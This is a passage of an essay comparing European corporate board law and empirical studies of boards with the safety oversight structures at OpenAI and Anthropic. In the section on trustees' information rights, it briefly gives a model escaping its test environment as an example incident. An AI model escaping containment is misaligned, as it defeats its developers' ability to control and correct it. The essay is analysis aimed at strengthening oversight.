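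### The Dutch list and the works council's pause

Dutch law itself lists the decisions that need approval in structure companies, the large companies that must have a supervisory board. Their managers need the board's approval to issue shares, begin or end a lasting partnership of major importance, make an investment worth at least a quarter of the company's capital and reserves, dismiss many employees at once, or file for bankruptcy. As in Germany, a deal with an outsider usually stands even if managers did not get approval.

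At an AI company, this list would probably cover a contract for a new data centre but not the release of a model, which costs little once the model is trained. OpenAI's committee has a veto defined by subject instead of size, which suits its purpose much better. But people can argue for weeks about whether something is a "safety and security" matter, while it is easy to check whether an investment exceeds a quarter of a company's capital. A short list of named events would avoid most of these arguments. It could include any outside release, any staff use of a model at OpenAI's Critical threshold, and any restart of training after an incident.

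Dutch works councils have a weaker power that may suit safety overseers well. Managers must ask for the council's advice before certain major decisions, including the introduction of important new technology. If they decide against that advice, they must normally wait a month before acting, during which the council can challenge the decision at the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam. The council cannot veto these decisions, but managers know that ignoring its advice means a delay and perhaps a lawsuit. An observer without a vote could have a similar right to an automatic pause, which would be easier to negotiate than a veto.

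### Whether rare refusals mean weak boards

Companies do not have to publish how often their supervisory boards refuse consent, and there seem to be no reliable figures. Formal refusals are probably rare. This may be because boards approve whatever managers want, or because managers drop or change proposals they expect the board to refuse.

A board's refusal rate alone doesn't show how well it prevents bad decisions. Suppose managers at two companies each plan 100 major decisions a year, 20 of them bad. One company has a careful board, so its managers fix 18 of the bad plans before submitting them, and the board refuses the other 2. The other company has a careless board, so its managers submit all 20 unchanged, and the board refuses 2. Both boards refuse 2% of proposals, but the careless one lets 18 bad decisions through.

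Germany's experience with employee representatives suggests that managers do adjust in advance. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, employees and shareholders each hold half the supervisory board seats, and the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote to break ties. Hopt reports that in nearly all cases the two sides compromise before the chair needs it. Employees therefore have much more influence than their votes alone would give them, though Hopt also blames the system for slower decisions and resistance to restructuring.

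A special law for Volkswagen requires two-thirds of its supervisory board to approve building or moving a factory. Employee representatives hold half the seats, so managers cannot move a factory if all the representatives object. This gives managers a strong reason to bargain with them before a vote.

These examples involve well-informed people with a strong interest in the outcome. Workers usually know when a factory is at risk, and managers know the workers will object. A safety committee has the same influence only if managers expect it to notice a problem and refuse. The laboratory experiment by Gillette and his colleagues supports this, because insiders rejected far more bad projects themselves when outsiders could block them.

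The best evidence of a committee's influence would be the proposals that changed before reaching it. OpenAI's committee has formally requested two delays and has held up other models just by asking for more data. OpenAI could publish how many models the committee reviewed each year and how many it approved unchanged, approved with conditions, delayed or refused. Those figures would reveal few trade secrets and would tell readers far more than the number of refusals alone.

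### Appointing and dismissing managers

A German supervisory board appoints managers for renewable terms of up to five years. It can dismiss them early only for good cause, such as a serious breach of duty or an inability to do the job. A shareholder vote of no confidence also counts as cause, unless the shareholders' reasons were clearly arbitrary.

Requiring good cause for dismissal protects managers who honestly disagree with the board. This may encourage them to speak openly, but it also means they cannot always be dismissed for ignoring an overseer's safety advice. Hopt adds that small shareholders rarely use their rights, while a controlling shareholder usually gets its way in the end through its influence on the board.

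A dismissal takes effect at once, even if the manager sues, and stands unless a final court ruling overturns it. But reaching the decision can be slow in companies where employees hold half the board seats. A two-thirds majority of the board can remove a chief executive in an afternoon. If the vote falls short, a committee of board members has a month to propose a solution. A simple majority is then enough, and the chair can use a second vote if the board is still tied. This process may take more than a month, which is too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

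The supervisory board of a Dutch structure company appoints and dismisses managers, but it must tell shareholders about a planned appointment and hear them before a dismissal. At other Dutch companies, shareholders make both decisions, but the supervisory board can usually suspend a manager. Suspension suits emergencies because overseers need only enough doubt about a manager to want them out of the way during an investigation.

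Overseers need protection from dismissal too. German shareholders need three-quarters of the votes cast to remove a supervisory director they elected, unless the articles set a different majority. Shareholders of a Dutch structure company can dismiss the whole supervisory board for loss of confidence, but only the Enterprise Chamber can remove a single member, so a lone director who asks awkward questions is fairly safe.

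Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano do not appear to have comparable protection. The California Attorney General's memorandum names Kolter as the committee's chair only at the time of the restructuring. OpenAI must give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it replaces a member. Nonprofit boards usually choose and remove their own directors, so the other nine members of the Foundation's board could probably remove both men. Removing them would cause a public outcry, especially after the dismissals of October 2026, but an overseer's job security should not depend on bad publicity.

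### Managers who become overseers

A supervisory board can lose its independence even when nobody breaks the rule against serving on both boards at once. In Germany, chief executives often used to retire and immediately become chair of the supervisory board, where they oversaw successors they had often helped to choose.

Since 2009 a former manager of a listed company has had to wait two years before joining its supervisory board. Hopt credits the rule with stopping the old practice of moving there directly, though he notes that critics find it too broad and inflexible. The rule has a large exception for companies with a dominant shareholder, where no wait applies if shareholders with more than 25% of the votes propose the candidate.

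Hans Dieter Pötsch was Volkswagen's finance director from 2003 until October 2015, when he became chair of its supervisory board a few weeks after the diesel scandal broke. He had sat on the management board for the whole period in which the company sold cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Oversight was not simply captured, because the supervisory board claimed damages from his former colleague Martin Winterkorn in 2021, while Pötsch was still chair, but it took more than five years to do so.

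Even a strict two-year wait would do little about risks that take years to surface. Volkswagen's engineers turned to emissions-cheating software in 2006 and regulators exposed it in 2015, so a manager who left in 2012 could have joined the supervisory board in 2014 and still had past decisions to defend. AI companies move faster, but a former research chief might still have to judge the safety of training methods that he or she introduced.

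Maassen and van den Bosch raised doubts about the independence of Dutch boards in 1999, before the Netherlands adopted its current governance code. The code treats anyone who worked for the company in the previous five years as not independent, and advises that a former manager should never chair the supervisory board. Companies can depart from this advice if they explain why.

Supervisory chairs also began to take the job more seriously. Bezemer, Peij and colleagues (2012), in *The changing role of the supervisory board chairman*, combined 30 interviews with data on the 100 largest listed Dutch companies between 1997 and 2007. Chairs became more involved in checking managers, spent considerably more time on the work and held fewer positions on other boards. Their age, length of service, gender and nationality hardly changed, so better oversight came mostly from similar people doing more.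 The interviewees were board members, who had reason to describe the change favourably, but the fall in outside positions does not depend on their opinions.

The memorandum with California sets no waiting period for former executives. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but an executive who left OpenAI last week could meet both conditions. This is not much of a concern with the two current outsiders, because Kolter came from a university and Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, about five years before his appointment.

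### Who could remove an OpenAI director

Germany bans sitting on both boards, with one exception. A supervisory director may stand in for a missing manager for up to a year, but must stop supervising during that time. The law also bars anyone who legally represents a subsidiary, including its managers, from the parent's supervisory board.

Sam Altman would therefore have to leave the Foundation's board if the Foundation were a German corporation. The other eight overlapping directors are not executives, and German law lets outsiders sit on the supervisory boards of both a parent and its subsidiary. But those boards only supervise, while the board of OpenAI Group makes business decisions. OpenAI has one problematic overlap if its company board is closer to a supervisory board, and nine if it is closer to a management board.

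The nine overlapping directors in the *OpenAI Report Card*'s count are:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both
- Sam Altman
- Adam D'Angelo
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann
- Paul Nakasone
- Adebayo Ogunlesi
- Nicole Seligman
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI added to both boards in July 2026

If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, as Delaware law provides by default, it needs six of its eleven votes to remove a director of the company. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine overlapping directors to join them in voting out a colleague. That colleague could also vote, unless a conflict-of-interest rule prevented it.

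The Foundation's control adds something when the company's own board refuses to act. Suppose some of the directors who sit on both boards want to cancel a release, and Kolter and Christiano agree with them. The company's board can cancel it with five of nine votes. If that board refuses, six of the Foundation's eleven directors could vote to replace some of the company's directors.

| Overlapping directors in favour of cancelling | Company's board (needs 5 of 9) | Foundation's board (needs 6 of 11) |
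|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 votes, fails | 5 votes, fails |
| 4 | 4 votes, fails | 6 votes, passes |
| 5 | 5 votes, passes | 7 votes, passes |

If each overlapping director votes the same way on both boards, the two outsiders change the result only when exactly four overlapping directors agree with them. Before Christiano joined, the Foundation's board had ten members and still needed six votes, so Kolter alone could not have changed the result in these cases. Christiano's appointment therefore gave the outsiders only very slight influence over the Foundation's control of the company.

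Directors who sit on both boards may vote differently on the two, since they owe different duties on each. The annual training on those duties is meant to achieve this, but doing so means overruling, as Foundation directors, what they have just decided as company directors.

Shareholders can also remove company directors. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. They can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, which would be three of nine directors.

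When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Removing a director over the Foundation's objection would have taken two-thirds of the shares, or about 90% of those the Foundation didn't hold, so it would have required Microsoft's support. New share issues will have changed these percentages and may make removal easier. The Foundation alone would choose the replacement, so investors could remove a cautious director but not choose a less cautious successor. The threat of removal may still influence a director who wants to keep the seat.

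The coalition also raises the possibility that, if most Foundation directors are loyal to the company, their power of appointment mainly protects its managers from its big investors. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Hopt makes a similar point about German takeover law, which lets managers resist a hostile bid if the supervisory board consents. He argues that lawmakers expected the two boards and the employees to join forces against unwelcome buyers.

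The business interests of the overlapping directors add to the doubt. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and argues that most directors have ties to OpenAI's business that could affect their judgment. The *Report Card* adds that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner, and that D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a supplier with a $20 billion contract. Such ties are common on company boards, and customers can be demanding critics. But the company's board decides whether its own directors count as independent, which is a weak check on this problem.

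### The votes on the safety committee

Inside Philanthropy still lists D'Angelo as a member of the committee. If Nakasone and Seligman have also stayed, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

Assuming the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need only one of those three to block a release. This is much easier than finding four allies on the Foundation's board, so refusing a decision is a more realistic threat than removing the people who made it. But the three could also approve a model over the two outsiders' objections. OpenAI could change this by requiring the chair's consent to every release, or by adding another outsider and moving one of the three off the committee.

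### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies mainly on the power to choose directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing but give it the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees do not sit on the board, own no shares in the company, and are independent of its managers and investors. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

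The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that there were four in late October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. None serves alongside the people they oversee, whereas nine of OpenAI's eleven Foundation directors do. But none is an AI researcher, so they may be less able than Kolter or Christiano to question managers closely on technical matters.

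A fifth seat was empty after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may be an excellent choice, but overseers who hope for a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Germany's waiting period does not cover moves from overseer to manager, and a waiting period for trustees joining the company would be sensible.

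#### What the trust can do

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. In early October it had filled only three of those seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). It had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares elect.

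The empty seat left the board evenly split between directors chosen by the trust and the rest. The trust had the right to choose a majority, but because the chief executive breaks ties, its directors could not outvote the others. The split would matter only if the trust's directors voted together against the rest, and directors owe their loyalty to the company, not to whoever chose them. Still, a trust that leaves a seat empty gives up its main power, which is to choose directors.

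The trust may also be able to block important decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Anthropic has not disclosed the terms of this power. Kahn describes a weaker role, in which trustees advise managers on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. Both accounts could be true if the trust can veto changes to the company's structure but only advise on its AI models. Until Anthropic publishes the terms, outsiders should not count on the trust to veto a release.

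#### How its powers could change

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation lets the company convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agree. Loops found no clause in the certificate that would let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has not published how large that majority must be.

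A stock market listing would put more pressure on the arrangement. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Under the terms described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the trust would keep its right to elect a majority of directors. The seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders would have little power to push the trust or the founders towards faster releases. Whether that helps or harms safety depends on how cautious the founders are.

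The trust's control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the company does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust still chooses its own directors, so she would mainly influence the other seats.

Once most of the founders have gone and their special shares no longer exist, the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If the trust had no wider right of removal, it might need up to three annual elections to replace all its directors, which would make it slower to act just when the founders were no longer there to protect the mission.

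#### What the trustees can learn

The trustees' rights to information are the least public part of the arrangement. In 2023 Anthropic said it must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Its 2024 safety policy required the board to consult them before changing the policy. Neither rule covers an ordinary incident, such as a model escaping its test environment, and Anthropic has not published any rule that lets trustees attend board meetings, as Kolter does at OpenAI.

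The directors the trustees choose are better placed. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. They have votes on the board and a director's legal right to inspect the company's records, which OpenAI's two outsiders lack at OpenAI Group. But they are also part-time, and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies. The trustees would need to hear from them regularly to judge whether they were doing the job well, and to replace them if not.

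## Studies of what board structure changes

To test whether overseers' powers change what companies do, researchers have compared companies' profits, dismissals, wages, borrowing and losses. Most found little difference between companies with one board and those with two, and hardly any looked at harm to people outside the company. There is better evidence, though still not firm, that companies lose less in a crisis when their overseers understand the business.

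### Dismissals after poor results

A board that monitors managers well should replace them when results are bad, so researchers can test boards by how closely turnover among top managers follows poor years. Jungmann (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Corporate Governance in One-Tier and Two-Tier Board Systems*, examined financial performance and board turnover at the largest companies listed in London and Frankfurt, covering 400 financial years in total. Jungmann concluded that the British and German systems were both effective means of control, with neither superior.

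However, other differences between Britain and Germany could hide a real effect of board structure. Large German companies have worker representatives and often a dominant shareholder, and large British ones usually have neither. The sample is also small for studying dismissals. If one chief executive in ten leaves each year, 400 financial years contain about 40 departures, and only some of those follow bad results.

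French law has let companies choose between one board and two since 1966, which allows a comparison within one country. Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, found that chief executives' departures depended more on performance at companies with two-tier boards, which they took as a sign of closer monitoring. But Nguyen (2011), in *Ownership Structure and Board Characteristics as Determinants of CEO Turnover*, found that among the largest French listed companies from 1994 to 2001, two-tier boards were less likely than single boards to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance.

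Dismissals are so rare that choosing different companies or years could reverse the result. Until someone explains the conflict, it is not safe to assume that a separate supervisory board is better at removing failing managers, although dismissing managers is its main power. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about dismissals over safety, because a board can react to a safety failure only if someone tells it.

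Belot and colleagues also found that companies where insiders knew far more than outsiders tended to choose a single board, while companies where the people in control had more chance to enrich themselves tended to choose a two-tier board. This fits the friendly-boards model, in which an overseer who depends on managers for information does better by working closely with them.

An AI developer is an extreme case of insiders knowing more than outsiders, and most French companies in its position would put their overseers on the board. But French companies choose the structure that suits their shareholders or whoever controls the company, not the public, so an AI company should not necessarily copy them.

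### Why companies choose one structure or the other

Because companies choose the structure that suits them, a simple comparison between the two kinds can mislead. Economists call this problem selection.

Suppose there are 1,000 companies, half of them in a hazardous business, and that a supervisory board halves any company's risk of an accident. Without one, a hazardous company has a 10% chance of an accident each year and a safe company has a 2% chance. Hazardous companies have more reason to want a supervisory board, so 400 of them choose one, compared with 100 of the safe companies.

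| | Hazardous companies | Safe companies | Expected accidents a year | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a supervisory board | 400 | 100 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 4.2% |
| Without a supervisory board | 100 | 400 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 3.6% |

Supervisory boards prevent half of accidents, but a researcher who compared only the last column would conclude that they make accidents slightly more common.

*Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe* (Gelter and Siems, 2026) is the largest study of how companies choose between one-tier and two-tier boards. It covers 147,000 public companies, most of them not listed on a stock exchange, in 14 European countries that allow either structure. Gelter and Siems inferred each company's structure from its directors' job titles, then tested which features were associated with having two tiers. The table shows the features that mattered in several countries.

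| Feature | Countries | Odds of having two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Listed on a stock exchange | Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Lithuania, Luxembourg | 20 to 55 times higher |
| No directors who own shares, compared with all directors owning shares | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania, Slovenia | 3 to 20 times higher |
| Enough employees for a legal right to board seats | Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Netherlands | 1.8 to 6 times higher |
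| Twice as many shareholders | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Netherlands, Romania | 32% to 93% higher |
| Twice as old | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Netherlands, Romania | 18% to 134% higher |

Only 31 of 35,347 Danish public companies have two-tier boards, so even if the odds were 25 times higher for listed companies, about 2% of them would have a supervisory board.

Some of these patterns suggest that companies want supervision when they need it. A company with many shareholders, few of whom work there, has more reason to appoint someone to watch the managers. Financial companies also generally prefer two-tier boards, perhaps because they need stronger oversight.

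Companies also choose board structures for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Gelter and Siems suggest that some choose two tiers to keep worker representatives and women away from the board that manages the business. Company lawyers in Romania told them that politicians and officials wanted seats on the supervisory boards of former state enterprises. Dutch finance companies go against the general pattern by preferring one board, probably because many are shell companies set up for tax reasons that want the cheapest structure. Many companies also keep the form that was normal in their country before the law offered a choice.

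Gelter and Siems observed companies at a single point in time, so they do not claim to show what causes a company to choose one board structure over the other. Their main lesson for other studies is that companies with two-tier boards tend to be older and more widely owned, and are more often listed. Any of these differences could on its own affect profit and risk.

Selection will also affect any comparison of AI companies. OpenAI has its present structure partly because two attorneys general were worried about its restructuring. If OpenAI had more accidents than a rival without a safety committee, that wouldn't show that the committee was useless, because regulators may have pressed hardest where they saw the most danger. Fewer accidents would be just as hard to interpret, since a cautious company might both set up a committee and have fewer accidents anyway.

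### Comparing similar companies

Researchers can reduce the problem by pairing each company with a similar one that chose the other structure. Gelter and Siems (2024) did this for European companies in *Elective Corporate Governance* and found few significant differences in revenue, cash and borrowing. Companies that changed their structure when the law first allowed it did no better than those that kept the old one. However, pairing deals only with differences that researchers can measure, and a company's attitude to risk is hard to judge from its accounts.

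Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. Gelter and Siems's 2026 review cites a study by Sayari and Marcum, which found that European companies with one board usually had a higher market value relative to their assets. Fard and Chung found that single boards were more likely to side with the chief executive and raise the chief executive's pay. Hornuf and colleagues found no significant difference in financial performance between one-board and two-board companies that had taken the EU's own corporate form, which allows either structure. Results from France and Italy are mixed.

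Researchers can also follow the same company as its board changes, which controls for differences between companies that stay fixed over time. *German Supervisory Board Size and Composition* (Bermig, 2012) did this for 294 listed German companies from 1998 to 2007. The size and membership of the supervisory board had no consistent effect on market value or profit. Companies with women on the board adjusted their accounts less to make profits look better or steadier (earnings management). But companies can change a board because their circumstances have changed, so this method does not fully isolate the board's effect either.

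### The German reform of 1994

The best evidence comes from a German reform that removed the requirement for worker directors from some companies and kept it for similar ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares the two groups. Both kept their supervisory boards, so the study measures the effect of who sits on the board, not of having two boards.

From 1952, German stock corporations had to give workers at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board, except for small companies owned entirely by one family. In 1994 the government wanted to abolish the rule for stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper chamber of parliament, wanted to keep it. In late May the two sides agreed to abolish it only for those incorporated on or after August 10, 1994. Older companies had to keep their worker directors permanently.

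A company incorporated in July 1994 therefore had worker directors, while a very similar one incorporated in September did not. The parties reached their compromise only weeks before the law passed, so companies had little chance to plan around the date. Jäger and colleagues checked for a rush of new companies just after the deadline and found none. An old company also could not escape the rule by closing and reincorporating as a stock corporation.

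The researchers compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the deadline with those founded in the two years after. To remove any effect of company age, they made the same comparison among private limited companies, which the reform did not affect. They also checked that the law had changed who sat on boards. Among small listed companies, workers held 29.9% of supervisory seats in those founded before 1994 and 3.0% in those founded afterwards.

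Worker directors did not noticeably raise wages. The researchers estimated how much more each company paid than others would pay the same workers. This premium was between 0.4% and 2.3% higher at companies with worker directors, too small a difference to distinguish clearly from zero, and the main comparison ruled out an effect above 4%. Pay within these companies was no more equal. Workers' share of the value the company produced was, if anything, about three percentage points lower, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

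The study found that companies with worker directors had more buildings and equipment than companies without them. Many economists had expected the opposite, because investors might stay away if they feared that workers would take the returns. Output per worker was also 2% to 8% higher at the companies with worker directors, but they were no more or less profitable. About half of each group still existed after 20 years.

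Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of the rule requiring worker directors, not the effect of having them. Some new companies grew past 500 employees and had to appoint worker directors anyway, and some old ones were exempt because a family owned them, so the measured effects are a little smaller than the effects of having worker directors. The companies were also mostly small and unlisted, so the results may not carry over to a company as large as OpenAI.

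### What worker directors reveal about a minority vote

Worker directors on these boards had a vote and full rights to information, but not a majority. They presumably wanted higher wages but did not get them, which suggests that a well-informed minority cannot force through a decision that costs the majority money. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano hold two votes on the OpenAI Foundation's board, a smaller share than the German workers had.

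However, the wage result may understate what a board minority can do. German workers already have influence through works councils and through unions that negotiate minimum pay for whole industries, so seats on the supervisory board may have added little. OpenAI's safety overseers have no union or works council behind them, which makes them more dependent on their seats but may also make them easier to ignore.

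Workers also seem to have gained in a less visible way, since companies with worker directors invested more, and workers benefit when a company invests in its factories. Supervisory boards usually decide unanimously, so the other directors may have compromised with the workers on investment but not on pay. A minority of safety directors might likewise lose an open dispute over a release date but gradually win more money for testing and security. Counting only the releases they stopped would miss this influence.

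Larger minorities may do better, although the evidence is old and weak. Jäger and colleagues cite Svejnar, who found that wages rose by 6% in iron, steel and mining after a 1951 law gave workers in those industries half the seats. That study compared average wages across industries, so other changes in those industries could explain the result. A 1976 law gave workers in other large companies half the seats but left the tie-breaking vote with the shareholders' side. FitzRoy and Kraft found that it had only small effects on labour costs.

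Worker directors are comparable to safety directors in that both represent an interest that managers and investors might otherwise neglect, but their legal positions differ. Worker directors, like all directors, must put the company's interest first, as Sadowski explains in *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany* (2021), so one who votes only for higher wages is not doing the job properly. At OpenAI, the mission-only rule gives legal support to a safety overseer who argues for caution.

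Worker directors have better sources inside the company than Kolter and Christiano do. Sadowski cites a survey by Gerum in which 97% of employee representatives on supervisory boards also sat on a works council. They hear from colleagues every day, while Kolter and Christiano rely mostly on meetings and papers. But worker directors have less power in one respect, because they can only vote, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can refuse its approval. The German results are therefore a better guide to the two men's influence on the Foundation's board than to their influence on the committee.

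### Financial experience and losses at German banks

The studies described so far provide little evidence on whether overseers need to understand the business. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, tested this on the 29 largest German banks during the financial crisis. Their study comes closest to examining expert overseers in a disaster, because many banks had bought complicated American mortgage investments whose risks few of their supervisory directors could judge.

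Hau and Thum collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members and scored each person on 14 questions. Three were about education, such as whether the member had a degree in business or economics. Six were about finance, including whether the member had worked in financial markets, in the United States, or since 1990. Five were about management. For the 25 banks where this was possible, they added up write-downs and losses from the beginning of 2007 to September 2008.

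Banks with less financial experience on their supervisory boards lost more. State-owned banks had the least experience and did worst. About 37% of the owners' representatives at private banks had worked in financial markets, compared with 10% at state-owned banks. For experience in American financial markets, the most relevant kind, the figures were 21% and 3%.

After adjusting for size, Hau and Thum found that state-owned banks lost two to three times as much as private ones. (They describe the gap as 73% to 110%, but their regressions use logarithms, so the same coefficients imply that losses were about 2.1 to 3.0 times as large.)

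This could mean that state-owned banks were badly run for other reasons. Hau and Thum used the number of politicians on each board to isolate the effect of competence. Politicians get their seats because the state owns the bank, not because anyone expects losses, and they tend to know less about finance. If banks with more politicians lost more, and politicians affected losses only through their lack of expertise, then that lack caused the losses.

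The second condition is doubtful. Politicians might push a bank to lend to favoured projects, and a bank that expects taxpayers to rescue it may take more risks whoever sits on its board. State-owned banks also had weak core businesses, so their managers may have chased higher returns. Hau and Thum tested one rival explanation, that state-owned banks could not afford good managers, and found that these banks paid executives only 9.5% less than private banks did. The other explanations remain open, and with only 25 banks, a few large failures could account for most of the result.

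Hau and Thum write that a competent board might have helped either by restraining managers from making risky investments or by choosing better managers. They think the second explanation fits German banking practice better, because supervisory boards usually did not examine investment strategy closely.

At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano have a less direct say in choosing managers than a German supervisory board does, so their expertise would help mostly by letting them examine risky plans directly. Few of the German boards seem to have tried this.

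### Later studies of bank boards

In a follow-up, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) list studies of bank boards in Europe, the United States, Asia and Africa, most of which found that banks with more competent boards earned higher returns. They concede that this is not direct evidence that competent boards cause higher returns, but they see no reason why successful banks would pay for competent boards that did nothing for them. However, successful banks could have more competent boards simply because capable people prefer to join well-run banks, where the work is more pleasant and their reputations are safer.

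Some later studies looked at bank bailouts, an outcome closer to disaster. Fernandes and colleagues studied 72 banks in 17 countries during the financial crisis and found that those whose boards had more financial and managerial experience were less likely to need a government bailout. Fernandes and Fich studied 479 American banks and found that financial experience gained inside the bank was associated with stronger capital and less need for government money, while experience gained elsewhere had no clear effect.

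If the American result holds more widely, outside safety overseers like Kolter and Christiano may need time inside the company before their expertise is much use. They know AI well but not necessarily how OpenAI works. Christiano's earlier years at OpenAI could help, though the company has changed a great deal since then.

Hau and his co-authors measured the boards of the German banks again in 2023, when 17 of the original 29 remained. The boards had improved only slightly, and most banks that ranked low on financial experience in 2008 still ranked low. Since 2009 German law has required supervisory directors of banks to have the knowledge and experience for the job. The financial regulator can object to unsuitable candidates, but it has rejected very few. A general rule that overseers must be competent therefore changes little unless someone enforces it, and the same would be true of a rule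 for AI safety committees.

### Risk as distinct from profit

Profit is a poor guide to risk because a dangerous strategy can be profitable for years. German state banks looked safer in 2006 than in 2008, though nothing about their boards had changed. Some researchers have measured risk more directly, usually through borrowing, cash reserves or how close a company came to failure.

Borrowing makes a company more fragile because it must repay lenders even in a bad year. An earlier version of *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) found that worker directors had no clear effect on how much companies borrowed or what interest they paid. Lenders would probably have charged less if they had thought worker directors made companies safer. Sadowski reviews six studies of German worker representation, mostly at larger companies, and reports higher borrowing and lower working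 capital (the money available for day-to-day business). Bermig found that companies with employee representatives held less cash.

These results are hard to interpret. A company that borrows more and keeps less cash is less able to absorb losses. But it may be able to do so only because lenders trust its managers not to gamble, in which case the board has made the company more careful.

The bank studies have the same problem. Two studies in the 2024 list, one covering banks in 18 countries and the other in 8, found that banks with more financial experience on their boards performed better, but the effects on risk were mixed. Another study, of 30 European banks, found that those with more experienced boards had steadier share prices but were closer to insolvency on a standard measure.

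In two Portuguese studies, banks with better-educated boards had lower returns on assets but higher returns on shareholders' equity. Borrowing more produces this combination, so the educated boards may have been taking more risk while their shareholders saw only better returns.

All of these measures describe danger to the company or its lenders, not to the public. Serious accidents are also too rare to study with ordinary methods. If 1% of companies without a good overseer have a serious accident each year, and a good overseer halves that rate, a study with 200 financial years in each group, the same total as Jungmann's, would expect two accidents in one group and one in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher would need about 4,700 financial years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Collecting that much data from five AI companies in each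 group would take more than 900 years.

The studies therefore don't show whether board structure prevents accidents. They do rule out the claim that moving overseers onto a separate board reliably makes companies more cautious, because that effect should have appeared in the borrowing, cash or survival of thousands of European companies, and it has not. Overseers' knowledge seems to matter more than which board they sit on, although the evidence for that comes mainly from banks.

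Researchers who want to study AI safety overseers should measure outcomes that are more common than disasters. They could record how long a technical team's warning takes to reach the overseer, how many planned tests managers skip before a release, and how often a model's safeguards change after the overseer asks a question. AI companies already have this information, and data from a few dozen releases might be enough to show whether an overseer makes a difference.

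## Observer seats in venture-backed companies

Unlike the directors in all those studies, board observers cannot vote. Among investors, venture capital funds, which back young private companies, have the most experience with observers. Funds began negotiating rights to attend board meetings in the 1980s. Lawyers have described these rights in detail, but few researchers have measured what observers achieve.

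### What the contract grants and withholds

Unlike a director, an observer has no legal right to the company's information beyond what the contract gives. The contract typically lets the observer attend every board and committee meeting and receive all the papers directors receive, according to *The Board Observer*, Gasaway and Winter's memorandum for the law firm Skadden. Observers can usually also ask questions and join the discussion.

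The contract also usually lists exceptions, most commonly for legal advice. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice out of court. The privilege covers directors but not observers, so showing an observer the advice usually destroys it. The company can therefore remove legal advice from an observer's papers and ask the observer to leave while directors discuss it.

The exception for privileged material could seriously weaken safety oversight. After an accident, a company that expects lawsuits will often have lawyers run the investigation. Their report may be the best account of what went wrong, and the observer may have no right to read it, even if managers act in good faith. But privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a safety observer's contract could require managers to supply a separate written account of the facts.

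Many contracts also let the company withhold trade secrets, especially from an observer who works for a possible competitor. At an AI company, trade secrets include how staff trained a model, which is one of the first things a safety observer would want to know.

Boards can exclude observers for other reasons, such as a conflict of interest when directors discuss a deal with the investor who appointed the observer. Some boards also hold closed sessions. Kellblog's *The Proper Role of the Board Observer*, a post for start-up executives, explains that observers typically get the slides for the general session. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the company decides what an exception covers, and the observer can't see what is missing. With a list of withheld papers and the reason for each, a safety observer would at least know where to ask questions.

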